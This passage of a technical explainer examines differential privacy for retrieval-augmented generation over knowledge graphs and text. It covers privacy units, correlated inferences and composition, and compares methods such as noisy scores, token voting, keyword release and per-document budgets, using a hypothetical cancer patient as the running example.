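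$$\Pr[M(D) = y] = \frac{\exp\left(\varepsilon\,u(D,y)/2\Delta\right)}{\sum_{z}\exp\left(\varepsilon\,u(D,z)/2\Delta\right)}$$

where Δ is now the most that any score can change. Suppose a user asks which of three drugs is the most common among Dr Lee's patients, and 12 take tamoxifen, 9 take anastrozole and 3 take letrozole. The counts are the scores, and Δ = 1. At ε = 1 the software names tamoxifen 81% of the time, anastrozole 18% and letrozole 1%. At ε = 0.1 the chances are 40%, 34% and 26%, which is not much better than picking at random. The operator has to fix the list of options without looking at the private records. If the software built it from the patients' own prescriptions, a rare drug could appear on the list only because Ana takes it.

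Further processing of a differentially private output keeps the guarantee. If $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then so does $g(M(D))$ for every function $g$ that doesn't use the private data again. Razeghi and Rahimi rely on this rule when they move noisy scores back into the valid range, which reduces the error somewhat but can't recover the information the noise hid. The rule also means that a language model can turn a private result into fluent prose without weakening the guarantee, as long as it isn't also given the original records.

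### What counts as one unit

Differential privacy protects whatever neighbouring datasets differ in, and the operator chooses what that is. Near and Darais consider the choice of this unit of privacy in many ways more important than ε. In their example, one customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sold in a month. If the unit is a single purchase, an observer who knows what everyone else bought can't tell whether the total was 632 or 633, but may well be able to tell whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

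A knowledge graph offers at least four possible units.

| Unit | What it hides about Ana | What can still come out |
|---|---|---|
| One relation | whether she takes tamoxifen, if nothing else points to it | her illness, from her other relations |
| One entity with all its relations | whether she is in the graph at all | mentions of her in other entities' descriptions |
| One source document | anything that only one letter contains | whatever her other letters repeat |
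| One person across all documents | everything that comes from her own data | conclusions from other people's data |

Most existing methods for publishing private graphs protect single relations. In *SoK*, a survey of such methods, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) explain that one relation changes most results by a small, fixed amount, so the noise can be small. Versions of this guarantee often treat the list of entities as public, which may be fine for a company directory but would reveal who the patients are in a cancer clinic's graph.

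Protecting single relations also gives a whole person some protection, but that protection weakens quickly as the person's number of relations grows. A mechanism that protects each relation at ε protects any group of $k$ relations at $k\varepsilon$. MediGRAF, the hospital prototype, held about 600 relations per patient. To guarantee ε = 1 for an entire patient in this way, the operator would have to protect each relation at ε = 1/600. At that setting, software answering a yes-or-no question about one relation would be right 50.04% of the time.

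An operator can instead make the unit an entity together with all its relations. Removing one entity can remove links to every other entity, so this needs far more noise. According to *Efficient Lipschitz Extensions for High-Dimensional Graph Statistics and Node Private Degree Distributions* (2015), a system can publish the number of entities with noise of about 1/ε, but the number of relations needs noise of about $n/\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of entities. The graph that Liu and colleagues built from medical conversations had 12,283 entities and 28,046 relations. At ε = 1, a count of its relations would typically be off by about 12,000, compared with about 1 if the unit were a single relation.

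The noise has to be large enough to hide the best-connected entity the graph could contain, even if the question is about someone with three links, so Dr Lee's four hundred patients make answers about everyone noisier. An operator can limit this by capping the number of relations per entity. If no entity has more than 20, removing one changes the count by at most 20. But a cap of 20 would delete 380 of Dr Lee's patients from her list, so an answer about who she treats would be badly incomplete. It makes more sense to protect only the entities that represent people, since tamoxifen may have thousands of links and nobody needs to hide that the drug exists.

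When a language model builds the graph from documents, an operator could make each document the unit of privacy. This covers every fact the model extracted from one of Ana's letters. But if forty letters mention her tamoxifen, hiding any one of them achieves little, and the guarantee for all forty together weakens to 40ε. The sensitivity is also hard to work out. In systems such as LightRAG, which merge mentions of an entity into one profile, a letter about Ana can change the stored description of Dr Lee, which may then appear in answers about other patients.

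Near and Darais recommend protecting one person's entire contribution as the default. Operators usually do this by limiting how much each person contributes, for example to ten letters per patient, and scaling up the noise by the same factor. This requires knowing whom each document is about. If a letter in Ana's sister's file mentions Ana's cancer under family history, it counts toward both women's contributions, but software that sorts letters by patient number would count it only toward her sister's.

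An ε is meaningful only with its unit. A system with ε = 1 per relation may protect Ana much less than one with ε = 5 for everything about her.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Deleting Ana's diagnosis from the graph doesn't hide it if her drug and doctor still imply it. Adding noise only to the diagnosis would fail for the same reason.

Protecting every relation separately is better, but it protects the conclusion that Ana has cancer less than it protects each relation. Suppose that if Ana had no cancer, the graph would contain neither her diagnosis nor her links to tamoxifen and Dr Lee. The two possible graphs then differ by three relations, so the guarantee weakens from ε to 3ε. At ε = 1, an observer who initially put the chance of cancer at 1% could raise it to 17%, rather than the 2.7% that a guarantee of ε would allow. At ε = 5, they could become almost certain.

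*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) shows that connections between people's data can weaken the guarantee. If a database contains a woman and an identical twin whose record always matches hers, a guarantee of ε for each person lets an observer's beliefs about her shift as if it were 2ε. With $n$ identical records, it is $n\varepsilon$. The paper also proves a limit for weak connections. If $c$ measures the total influence of everyone else's data on any one person's, and $c$ is below 1, the effective ε is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-c)$, which is 4ε when $c$ is one half. When $c$ is above 1, there is no general limit. In a hospital graph, a prescription can almost determine a diagnosis, so an operator can't assume the connections are weak.

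The definition of differential privacy holds for any data, whether or not the records are independent. D'Silva and colleagues write that the guarantee assumes independent records, which graphs rarely have, but Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025), in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, call this kind of statement a mistake. Extra assumptions are needed only for the popular reading that an observer can't infer any single relation. Hehir and colleagues found that reading in several influential papers and showed that it can fail even when a system publishes only a noisy count of a graph's relations. For instance, suppose an observer knows that a drug trial enrolled either all forty patients on Ana's ward or none of them. From a published count of 39, with noise of about 1, the observer can infer that Ana is in the trial.

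Part of the difficulty is that a relation connects two entities. Hehir and colleagues borrow a distinction between "your secrets", which others can only learn if you share your data, and "secrets about you", which they may learn in other ways. Differential privacy protects the first kind. It isn't obvious which kind "Ana, treated by, Dr Lee" is, or whether it belongs to Ana, Dr Lee or both.

Some privacy definitions deal with connected facts directly. In Pufferfish privacy, the operator lists the secrets to protect and plausible assumptions about how the data arose, such as that patients on tamoxifen usually have breast cancer. The guarantee then covers the secrets under those assumptions. This fits Ana's case better, but the operator has to get the assumptions right, and the calculations are often intractable. D'Silva and colleagues found only one application of it to graphs. Hiding every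 possible difference between datasets would avoid the need for assumptions, but according to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, it would make any system almost useless.

### Protection that depends on meaning

Ordinary differential privacy treats all changes to a unit alike. Replacing tamoxifen with anastrozole, another breast cancer drug, counts the same as replacing it with ibuprofen. Hiding both changes equally well requires so much randomness that the output may keep little of the original meaning. Metric differential privacy relaxes this by using a distance $d$ between values:

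$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S]$$

Values with similar meanings are hard to tell apart, and the protection weakens as their meanings grow further apart. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (2019) applies this approach to text, which lets the output retain more information about the input.

Suppose tamoxifen is 0.1 away from anastrozole and 0.8 away from ibuprofen, and ε = 5. The bound for the two cancer drugs is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, so an observer who initially thought them equally likely could become at most 62% confident in one of them. For tamoxifen and ibuprofen, the bound is $e^{4}$, or about 55, and the observer could become 98% confident. An ordinary guarantee with ε = 0.5 would have limited the observer to 62% in both cases. The operator has given up hiding the kind of drug to hide the specific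 drug within that kind. This may be a bad choice for Ana, because someone who wants to know whether she has cancer doesn't care which cancer drug she takes.

Values of ε are also hard to compare between systems. *BRR* (2021), on protecting text on users' devices, points out that the bound also depends on the distance measure, so two systems with the same ε can offer different protection. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* describes RelGuard, a system that randomly replaces or deletes relations before indexing. The distance between two relations is at most 1, but the distance between two versions of a document is the sum over all its relations. RelGuard's formal guarantee covers what kind of relation connects two entities. Deletion also makes it harder to learn whether they are connected at all, but without a formal bound.

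### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't prevent conclusions about a person that could be drawn equally well without their data. Near and Darais give the invented example that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Removing one Joe from the data would barely change the statistic, but the statistic still supports a guess about every Joe. Similarly, a hospital could publish, with proper noise, that nearly all of Dr Lee's patients have cancer. Anyone who sees Ana leave Dr Lee's office could then infer that she probably has cancer, even if her record wasn't in the data. A definition that ruled this out would also rule out learning that smoking causes cancer, since we would learn something about every smoker.

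Differential privacy also doesn't cover data that reaches someone by another route. If an operator adds noise to the system's answers but also circulates an exact list of oncology appointments, the noise doesn't keep those appointments private.

Adding noise to the answers does not protect the graph from the host, which still stores the original, or from the model provider, which still receives the retrieved records as readable text. In local differential privacy, people add noise to their own data before handing it over, so they don't have to trust whoever collects it. But this usually makes the answers much less accurate, and D'Silva and colleagues found far fewer graph methods that use it than use the standard form.

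Sanitising documents before indexing, as RelGuard does, keeps the originals out of the index and away from the model that answers questions. But in the RelGuard experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini extracted the relations from the documents, so in a deployment built the same way, the model's provider would receive every letter about Ana before the software added any noise.

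## What does differential privacy cost when the source is text?

Most measurements of how much differential privacy degrades retrieval performance use text collections, usually Wikipedia. The systems tested fetch passages instead of triples, and the unit of privacy is usually one passage or document. An operator can add noise to the similarity scores, to the choice of each word in the answer, to a list of keywords, or to the documents before anyone searches them.

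Wherever a system adds noise, it has to beat the no-retrieval baseline, which is the same model answering without the documents. The baseline reveals nothing about the documents, so its ε is 0. A private system that scores below it gives worse answers and weaker privacy, and costs more to run.

### Noise on the similarity scores

ScoreShield, which Razeghi and Rahimi published in July 2026, computes the cosine similarity between the question and every stored passage, then adds a separate random number to each score. It changes any result above 1 to 1 and any below −1 to −1. Then it retrieves the passages with the highest scores, as an ordinary system would.

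At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.9, far wider than the range of the scores. A passage that matches the question almost perfectly, with a true score of 0.96, then ends up at 1 about 50% of the time, and an irrelevant passage with a true score of 0 does so about 46% of the time. In an index of 22,880 passages, the larger of the two that Razeghi and Rahimi used, more than 10,000 would tie for first place. Their method breaks ties in favour of the earlier passage in the index, so the model would receive passages from near the start of the index whatever the question was. At ε = 10, the standard deviation is about 1, and roughly 3,600 passages would still tie.

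The method was tested on FRAMES, a Google benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. A language model judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of Google's Gemma models. Ranges cover runs with different values of δ.

| Model | No retrieval | Unprotected retrieval | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
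| Gemma3-12B | 46.4 | 55.5 | 39.4 | 39.7–40.4 | 52.3–55.0 |
| Gemma4-26B | 26.1 | 62.3 | 4.7–5.3 | 4.9–6.1 | 36.0–50.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 10.2 | 47.8 | 0.6–1.0 | 1.7–1.8 | 28.0–39.7 |

Gemma4-26B scored between 4.61 and 6.07 in all its runs at ε of 1 and 10, compared with 26.09 without retrieval. Gemma3-12B lost only 6 or 7 points. Razeghi and Rahimi attribute the losses to misleading passages. The Gemma 4 models may also rely more on the passages they receive, and so fail on questions they could have answered from training, but the experiments did not test this.

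Only one run with ε of 10 or less beat the baseline without retrieval. In that run, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.46 at δ = 0.000001, against 75.85 for the baseline. The same model scored 74.76 at δ = 0.00001, even though that setting adds less noise, so the gain of 0.61 was probably chance.

At ε = 100 and δ = 0.01, Gemma3-12B scored 54.98, close to its 55.46 with unprotected retrieval. But ε = 100 gives almost no privacy guarantee, because it lets the probability of an output change by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that a passage was in the store could become certain of it. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.065, about a fifteenth of the difference between scores of 0.96 and 0. The δ is also far too large, since a system could expose about 229 of the 22,880 passages and still satisfy it.

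Even with a small ε, ScoreShield would not protect a hospital's records, because its guarantee covers the passages' scores and the resulting ranking but not their text. That was enough for FRAMES, because Wikipedia is public. If the passages were Ana's letters, the model would read them in full and write its answer from them. Razeghi and Rahimi say that protecting the text would need a further mechanism.

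The same noise also greatly reduces accuracy in systems without a language model. In a face recognition test, one system's accuracy at telling whether two photographs showed the same person fell from 99.70% to 61.67% at ε = 20. Guessing would get about 50%. A similarity score describes a single record, so noise that hides the record also hides whether it is relevant. The methods that do better add noise to a total that many records contribute to.

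### Noisy voting on each word

In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) had separate copies of a model vote on each token of the answer. The software retrieves, say, 50 documents and gives one to each of 50 copies. Each copy reads the question, its own document and the answer so far, then proposes the next token. The software counts the proposals, adds noise to the counts and keeps the token with the highest noisy count. Each document reaches only one copy, so replacing a document changes at most one vote, and a little noise is enough to hide the change.

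Every vote uses some of the privacy budget. With a total ε of 10 and an ε of 2 per token, the budget covers five tokens. In an example from Koga and colleagues, the question is what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is. The voting system wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out of budget before reaching "novel".

The improved version, DPSparseVoteRAG, saves privacy budget on words the model can predict without the documents. Before each vote, another copy of the model proposes a token without seeing any document. The software counts the voters that propose the same token and adds noise to the count. If the result is roughly half the voters or more, the software uses the token without spending any of the budget. For example, a model needs no private documents to write "Gatsby" after "The Great" when the question has already named the book. The software spends budget only when the documents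 lead the voters to a different word, such as "novel".

Koga and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with Wikipedia as the store. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. The improved version mostly beat the no-retrieval baseline once the total ε reached 10. With OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, it got 48% of the TriviaQA questions right at ε = 5, 57% at ε = 10 and 61% at ε = 40. The simpler version got 40%, 49% and 51% at the same ε values.

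These figures favour the method in two ways. For each ε, Koga and colleagues tried several settings, such as different numbers of voters, and reported the best result on the same questions. They also left out every question with fewer than 20 relevant documents in Wikipedia, because they expected a differentially private method to fail on those. Most questions about a single patient would have fewer than 20 relevant documents.

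Koga and colleagues acknowledge that using Wikipedia makes their results harder to apply to private records, because the models had probably read much of it in training. A model that knows nothing about a hospital's patients would score much lower without the documents, and that baseline would be easier to beat. But the model would also write fewer words correctly without them, so more words would need a vote that uses some of the privacy budget.

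An ε of 10 is a weak guarantee, since it lets the probability of an output change by a factor of about 22,000. Protection was better than that in one test, where Koga and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on a store of conversations between patients and doctors. The attack's AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when the voting system ran at ε = 10. The attack compared the system's answer with the doctor's real one, and a different attack might do better.

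Voting is also slow, because every voter has to produce every token. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, timed the improved version at 259 seconds per answer, compared with about 8 seconds for unprotected retrieval on the same hardware. An operator could run the voters in parallel, but that would still take about 50 times as much computation.

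### Releasing only shared keywords

Short factual questions usually need only a few words from the documents. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this to avoid paying for each token. Their method, DP-KSA, finds the words that many separate answers have in common and passes only those words to the model that writes the final answer. It relies on a technique called propose-test-release, which works as follows:

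1. The software retrieves the 80 passages most relevant to the question, and the model writes 80 answers, each from one passage.
2. The software counts how many answers contain each word and ranks the words by that count.
3. It proposes how many keywords to release by looking for a large drop between one word's count and the next. The choice is slightly random, because it depends on the private passages.
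4. It tests whether the drop is larger than 2, again with noise.
5. If the test passes, the software releases the words above the drop exactly as they are. If the test fails, it releases nothing.
6. The model answers the question using the keywords alone, or with no help if there are none.

The threshold is 2 because replacing one passage changes one answer. This can lower the count of the last word above the drop by 1 and raise the count of the first word below it by 1, so the drop shrinks by at most 2. If the drop is larger than 2, replacing any one passage leaves the same words on top, and publishing them reveals nothing about any single passage. The size of the drop could still reveal something, so the software adds noise to it. It also subtracts a safety margin so that a drop of 2 or less passes only with probability δ.

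Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and δ is 0.0001. The margin is then about 15, and the paper's conversion formula gives an ε of about 2.3 for the test. If "tamoxifen" appears in 45 of the 80 answers and the next most common word appears in 20, the drop is 25 and the test passes about 98% of the time. A drop of 17 would pass about half the time. If "tamoxifen" appears in only one answer, it will almost never get through.

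Tang and Wang used F1 to measure the overlap between generated and reference answers on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. With Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the F1 on Natural Questions was 21.67 with no retrieval, 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. On TriviaQA it rose from 55.12 with no retrieval to 56.92 at ε = 5. At ε = 1, the method's F1 on Natural Questions was about equal to or below the no-retrieval baseline.

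On 100 questions, changing one answer from completely wrong to completely right raises the average F1 by 1 point. The gain at ε = 2 is therefore equivalent to correcting less than one answer, and the gain at ε = 8 to correcting about three and a half. The effect is small but probably real, because the scores rose fairly steadily with ε across three models.

Some private runs scored higher than unprotected retrieval. Tang and Wang suggest that keywords from many answers can be as informative as full passages, especially when the passages are repetitive. But their unprotected system used only two passages, while the private one used 80, so the comparison doesn't show that the noise did no harm.

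At ε = 3, increasing the number of passages from 10 to 40 made little difference, increasing it from 40 to 80 improved the scores, and adding more after that didn't help. Larger models made better use of the keywords. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came close to unprotected retrieval, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version did worse with keywords than without them.

DP-KSA fails more safely than ScoreShield. When the noise is too strong, DP-KSA releases no keywords and the model answers without the store, whereas ScoreShield gives the model irrelevant passages. DP-KSA's privacy loss also doesn't grow with the length of the answer. But it has to generate 81 answers to produce one, and long answers that need more than a few keywords would probably be worse.

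Koga and colleagues set δ to 0.0001, as did Tang and Wang. That is far too large for Tang and Wang's store of 21 million passages. A hospital with a million letters would also need a much smaller δ, and therefore more noise than these experiments used.

### Replacing the documents

An operator can instead use the whole privacy budget once, to create a synthetic collection that replaces the originals. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) describes one such method, DP-SynRAG. It first groups similar documents by their keywords and embeddings, adding noise to keep the grouping private. A language model then rewrites samples of the documents in each group. To choose each word, DP-SynRAG combines the model's next-word predictions across many documents and adds noise, much as Koga and colleagues do with votes. Finally, a language model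 filters out poor texts.

Users then search only the synthetic texts, which are already differentially private, so they can ask any number of questions without increasing ε. Each document belongs to only one group, so the software can process the groups separately without adding their ε values together. An ordinary language model can answer each question from the synthetic texts in a single run, instead of the 50 or 80 that voting and keywords need.

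The drawback of synthetic text is that the operator has to decide what to keep before anyone asks a question. Synthetic letters made from a group of letters about breast cancer would include the usual drugs, side effects and follow-up appointments, but they would omit Ana's unusual reaction in March, because only one or two letters mention it. New letters would also need new synthetic texts, which would use more of the privacy budget.

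The privacy of synthetic text depends on the process that produced it. A model that rewrites a letter without noise may keep the patient's name, or enough detail to identify her. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that synthetic data alone does not fully prevent leakage. An operator buying a synthetic collection should therefore ask for its ε and its unit of privacy.

### Random projection

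Yao and colleagues propose a method that needs much less computation than any of these. They multiply every stored embedding and the question's embedding by the same secret table of random numbers, which shortens each embedding from, for example, 2,048 numbers to 100. This roughly preserves the similarities between embeddings, so the search still finds relevant records. Answering takes about as long as with unprotected retrieval.

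The method has no formal privacy guarantee, and Yao and colleagues don't claim one. They argue that differential privacy may be stronger than an operator needs to stop known attacks, and they measured leakage by running such attacks. On the Enron emails, an unprotected system leaked 217 personal items, such as phone numbers, and the system with projection leaked 3. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with Qwen3-4B, projection reduced leakage from 21.30% to 2.05%, about the same as for a model without retrieval. F1 was 95.43 with projection, 97.32 with unprotected retrieval and 90.18 without retrieval.

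Accuracy dropped more with a smaller model. On the same court cases with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 fell from 97.18 to 66.70, though that was still far above the 25.70 the model scored with no retrieval. Leakage fell from 37.92% to 2.16%. But the Llama model scored 32.82% on the leakage measure even with no store, which means much of its measured leakage can't have come from the private records.

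The projection seems unlikely to protect private text while keeping the answers accurate, because it changes the embeddings but the software still gives the model the original text of whatever it retrieves. Yao and colleagues explain that the projection sometimes replaces the best match with a close neighbour, so an attacker doesn't get the exact passage. This could work when several passages answer a question equally well, but not for a question about what Ana takes. If the search finds her letter, her doctor and a nosy acquaintance both get the answer, and if it doesn't, neither does.

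An example from Yao and colleagues suggests that some of the protection comes from failed retrieval. They asked which of two film directors, Pablo Trapero and Aleksander Ford, was born first. The protected system gave the right answer but invented both dates of birth, and its reasoning described recalling the dates rather than reading them in a record. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the real dates stayed hidden, but a doctor who received an invented date for Ana's last operation would not consider that a success.

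The attacks were also limited to 10 repeats of a question, or up to 200 questions in the tests where attackers adapted to earlier answers. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 questions in their main attack on GraphRAG. A measured leakage near zero shows only how these attacks did, whereas a formal guarantee limits what a later attack could recover.

A formal guarantee with a large ε can still permit a lot of leakage. In tests on C4, a large collection of web pages, an unprotected system leaked 358 items. Koga and colleagues' voting method leaked none at ε = 1, 79 at ε = 10 and 203 at ε = 20, while random projection leaked 23. Some of the items leaked under voting may be text that appears on many web pages, which voting is not designed to hide.

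Yao and colleagues also tested a version of random projection with a differential privacy guarantee, which limits the length of each projected embedding and adds Gaussian noise. On the court cases with Qwen3-4B, it scored between 85.19 and 86.43 for ε from 1 to 20, below the 90.18 the model scored without retrieval.

### Why shared facts survive the noise

The table compares the methods with the no-retrieval baseline. Tests and scoring differ between rows, so only the differences within each row are meaningful. Each ε covers a single question, though *Private-RAG* (2025) reports beating the baseline over 100 questions with a total ε of 10.

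| Method | Test | ε | No retrieval | With the method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores (ScoreShield) | FRAMES, Gemma4-26B | 10 | 26.09 | 6.07 | −20.02 |
| Noisy voting | Court cases, Qwen3-4B | 1 | 90.18 | 88.35 | −1.83 |
| Noisy voting | Court cases, Qwen3-4B | 10 | 90.18 | 93.48 | +3.30 |
| Shared keywords (DP-KSA) | Natural Questions, Llama 3.2 | 2 | 21.67 | 22.55 | +0.88 |
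| Shared keywords (DP-KSA) | Natural Questions, Llama 3.2 | 8 | 21.67 | 25.18 | +3.51 |
| Projection with noise | Court cases, Qwen3-4B | 10 | 90.18 | 86.43 | −3.75 |
| Projection without noise | Court cases, Qwen3-4B | none | 90.18 | 95.43 | +5.25 |

The gains under a formal guarantee are small, and they depend on many documents containing the same answer. Suppose 50 copies of a model each read one letter, and a user asks what Dr Lee usually prescribes for breast cancer. If 38 copies propose tamoxifen and 7 propose anastrozole, the exponential mechanism at ε = 1 is more than five million times as likely to choose tamoxifen as anastrozole. Without one of the 38 letters, it is still more than three million times as likely. The answer barely depends on any single letter, so the noise can hide each letter without changing the answer.

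Suppose the user asks what Ana takes, and only one letter mentions it. The software retrieves that letter and 49 others about similar patients. One copy proposes tamoxifen, and the other 49 either find no answer or propose drugs that other patients take. If those 49 agree on a different word, the odds against tamoxifen at ε = 1 are about 26 billion to one. If that word is the name of another drug, Ana's doctor could get a confident answer naming a drug she doesn't take.

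A better mechanism could not fix this, because differential privacy lets one letter change the chance of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. If the system would name tamoxifen one time in a thousand without Ana's letter, then with the letter it can name it at most about 0.3% of the time at ε = 1 and about 15% of the time at ε = 5. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so there is effectively no limit. A system can therefore answer reliably from a single letter only when ε is too large for the guarantee to hide what the letter says.

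The experiments fit this explanation. Koga and colleagues found that their method tended to do better on questions with more relevant documents, even after they dropped questions with fewer than 20. Tang and Wang found that keywords passed the test more often on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, and they think this is because TriviaQA's answers appear in more of the retrieved passages. Wikipedia suits these methods because many of its pages repeat the same facts. Medical records repeat general knowledge about drugs and diseases, but usually not the details of one patient's care.

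A patient with a long history is an exception. If 40 of the 50 letters are about Ana and all of them mention tamoxifen, the drug gets 40 votes and the system answers correctly. But anyone else can also learn her drug by asking. To protect Ana rather than just each letter, the operator would have to give all 40 letters to the same copy of the model, which would leave tamoxifen with one vote out of 50.

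## What happens to the guarantee when many questions are asked?

Most of the ε values in the text experiments cover a single answer. A hospital's system might give thousands of answers a day from the same letters, and an observer can combine them. Under the basic rule, called composition, the costs add up. If the software gives $T$ answers, and answer $t$ satisfies $(\varepsilon_t, \delta_t)$-differential privacy, then all the answers together satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with

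$$\varepsilon = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t, \qquad \delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

This holds even if a user picks each question after reading the earlier answers.

At ε = 1, one "yes" to the yes-or-no question about Ana and oncology raises an acquaintance's belief from 1% to 2.7%. A second "yes" with its own separate noise raises it to about 7%. If the acquaintance asks 100 times, about 73 of the answers will be true, so the majority is almost certain to be right.

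For 100 questions at ε = 10 each, the total ε is 1,000. The probability of an output could then change by a factor of $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits, so the guarantee gives no meaningful protection. A real system may leak far less than this limit allows, but the operator has no basis for promising that. Razeghi and Rahimi's noisy similarity scores recovered most of their accuracy only at ε = 100, which would total 10,000 over 100 questions.

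### When better accounting helps

Simple addition assumes that every answer pushes the observer as far as ε allows, always in the same direction. That is too pessimistic when the answers are very noisy. At ε = 0.1, 47.5% of yes-or-no answers are false, and the false ones partly cancel the true ones. A tighter rule, advanced composition, takes this into account. For $T$ answers that each have the same ε and δ = 0, it gives

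$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)} + T\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

where δ is a small failure probability for the whole series. When ε is small, the square root dominates, so four times as many questions cost only about twice as much.

In *From One Query to Many*, a critical survey of privacy accounting in RAG, Zhang (2026) calculated how much the best possible general bound saves over 100 answers. The table gives those results for δ = 0.000001, except for the first row, which is calculated from the formula above.

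| ε per answer | Simple sum | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 199.6 |
| 3 or more | 300 or more | within 0.001 of the sum |

At ε = 5, 99.3% of yes-or-no answers are true, so the privacy losses from different answers cancel out almost not at all. The text methods needed an ε of about 2 to 10 per answer to beat the no-retrieval baseline, and better accounting stops helping in that range. To keep the total ε for 100 answers at 10, the formula gives an ε of about 0.15 per answer, at which a yes-or-no answer would be true 54% of the time.

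### Charging a document only when it is used

An answer that made no use of Ana's letter would have come out the same without it, so it need not cost that letter anything. *Private-RAG* (November 2025) builds on this idea by giving each document its own budget. Its simpler method, MuRAG, works as follows:

1. Every document starts with a budget of $M\varepsilon_q$, where $\varepsilon_q$ is the cost of one answer and $M$ is the number of answers a document may contribute to. In the main experiments $M$ is 1.
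2. When a question arrives, the software scores the documents that still have enough budget and keeps those above a relevance threshold. The operator fixes the threshold in advance, without looking at the data.
3. The software charges $\varepsilon_q$ to every document above the threshold.
4. It takes the best 30 to 50 of them and writes the answer by noisy voting, using a variant of Koga and colleagues' method.
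5. A document that has spent its budget drops out of all later searches.

The guarantee is then $M\varepsilon_q$ per document, however many questions users ask. The threshold matters because whether a document passes it depends only on that document's score. If the software instead deducted privacy budget from the 50 best matches, adding Ana's letter could push another letter out of 50th place, so that letter's remaining budget would depend on hers. The disadvantage is that if 300 letters pass the threshold and the software uses 50, the other 250 lose budget without being used.

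A second version, MuRAG-Ada, sets a threshold for each question. It counts documents in narrow bands of scores, starting from the most relevant, adds noise to each count, and stops once the running total reaches the required number. This uses an ε of 1 per question, taken only from the privacy budgets of the documents it has counted.

The experiments used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA and retrieved from about 20 million Wikipedia passages. With a total ε of 10, both methods beat the same models without retrieval in most cases. Adding up the privacy losses of separate answers would have required a total ε above 1,000 for similar accuracy. The paper charts answer accuracy without listing the scores, and it plots the best of several settings for each method, which somewhat overstates the accuracy of all of them.

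With a total ε of 10 and $M$ = 1, a letter contributes to one answer at that full ε and is then no longer used. The budget protects the letter no better than one answer from Koga and colleagues' system would, but further questions can't weaken that protection.

Losing documents does little harm if no later question needs them. In the two question sets above, most documents were relevant to only one or two questions. *Private-RAG* also used 400 questions from MQuAKE, where groups of questions concern the same people and things. The next table gives precision, where a retrieved document counts as correct if it was among the 50 most relevant.

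| Questions | Fixed threshold | Noisy threshold per question | Exact threshold per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78.8% | 92.6% | 99.4% |
| TriviaQA | 72.2% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| MQuAKE (overlapping) | 17.6% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

Even an exact threshold reached only 43.5% on the overlapping questions, so noise in the threshold explains little of the loss. Most of the loss probably comes from earlier questions using up the documents that later ones needed. Raising $M$ from 1 to 5 improved both precision and answers but multiplied the total ε by five.

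In the extreme case, a user repeats the same question and only the first answer is good. *Private-RAG* suggests adding old answers to the store, which causes no further privacy loss because they are already differentially private. This helps Ana's doctor if a colleague has already asked what Ana takes. It doesn't help with a new question that needs the same letter, and if the first answer was wrong, the system would repeat the mistake.

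### What published guarantees leave out

Zhang, who co-wrote *Private-RAG*, compared five private RAG systems and found that their ε values mean different things. To interpret an ε value, a reader needs to know what it protects, how many questions it covers and which outputs it covers.

All five systems protect single documents, so at ε = 10 the general bound on ε for a patient with 20 documents is 200. If δ is 0.0001, just two documents raise the combined δ to about 2.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. None of the systems was tested on a collection that lists how many documents belong to each person. In ChatDoctor, the medical collection used in two of the evaluations, every conversation between a patient and a doctor is a separate document.

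None of the papers that report an ε per answer gives the number of questions. Zhang found no bound in them on the privacy loss over a series of answers.

The guarantees also depend on users seeing only the answers. An interface might list its sources so that a doctor can check an answer. If Ana's letter isn't in the store, the system can't show it. Differential privacy therefore requires that the system show the letter with probability at most δ when it is in the store, whatever ε is. A system that always displays the letters it used breaks this limit. Choosing at random which letters to display doesn't help, because each real letter could still appear with probability at most δ.

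Zhang also warns against treating failed attacks as proof of the guarantee. In two of the papers, membership inference attacks at ε = 10 had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.53, about the same as guessing, but the guarantee at that ε allows an AUC of up to 0.99995. The main results for three of the five systems are also near ε = 10. The methods start to be useful at roughly this value, but Zhang found no argument in the papers that it is safe for a real deployment.

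If documents drop out as users ask questions, the 90th answer may be much worse than the tenth, and average accuracy over 100 answers doesn't show this. Zhang recommends plotting accuracy against question number, which requires no extra experiments.

### Hubs would disappear first

Zhang gives a formula for how quickly a document drops out. Suppose questions arrive independently and a share $p$ of them charge a given document. With $M$ = 1, the chance that the document is still available for question $t$ is

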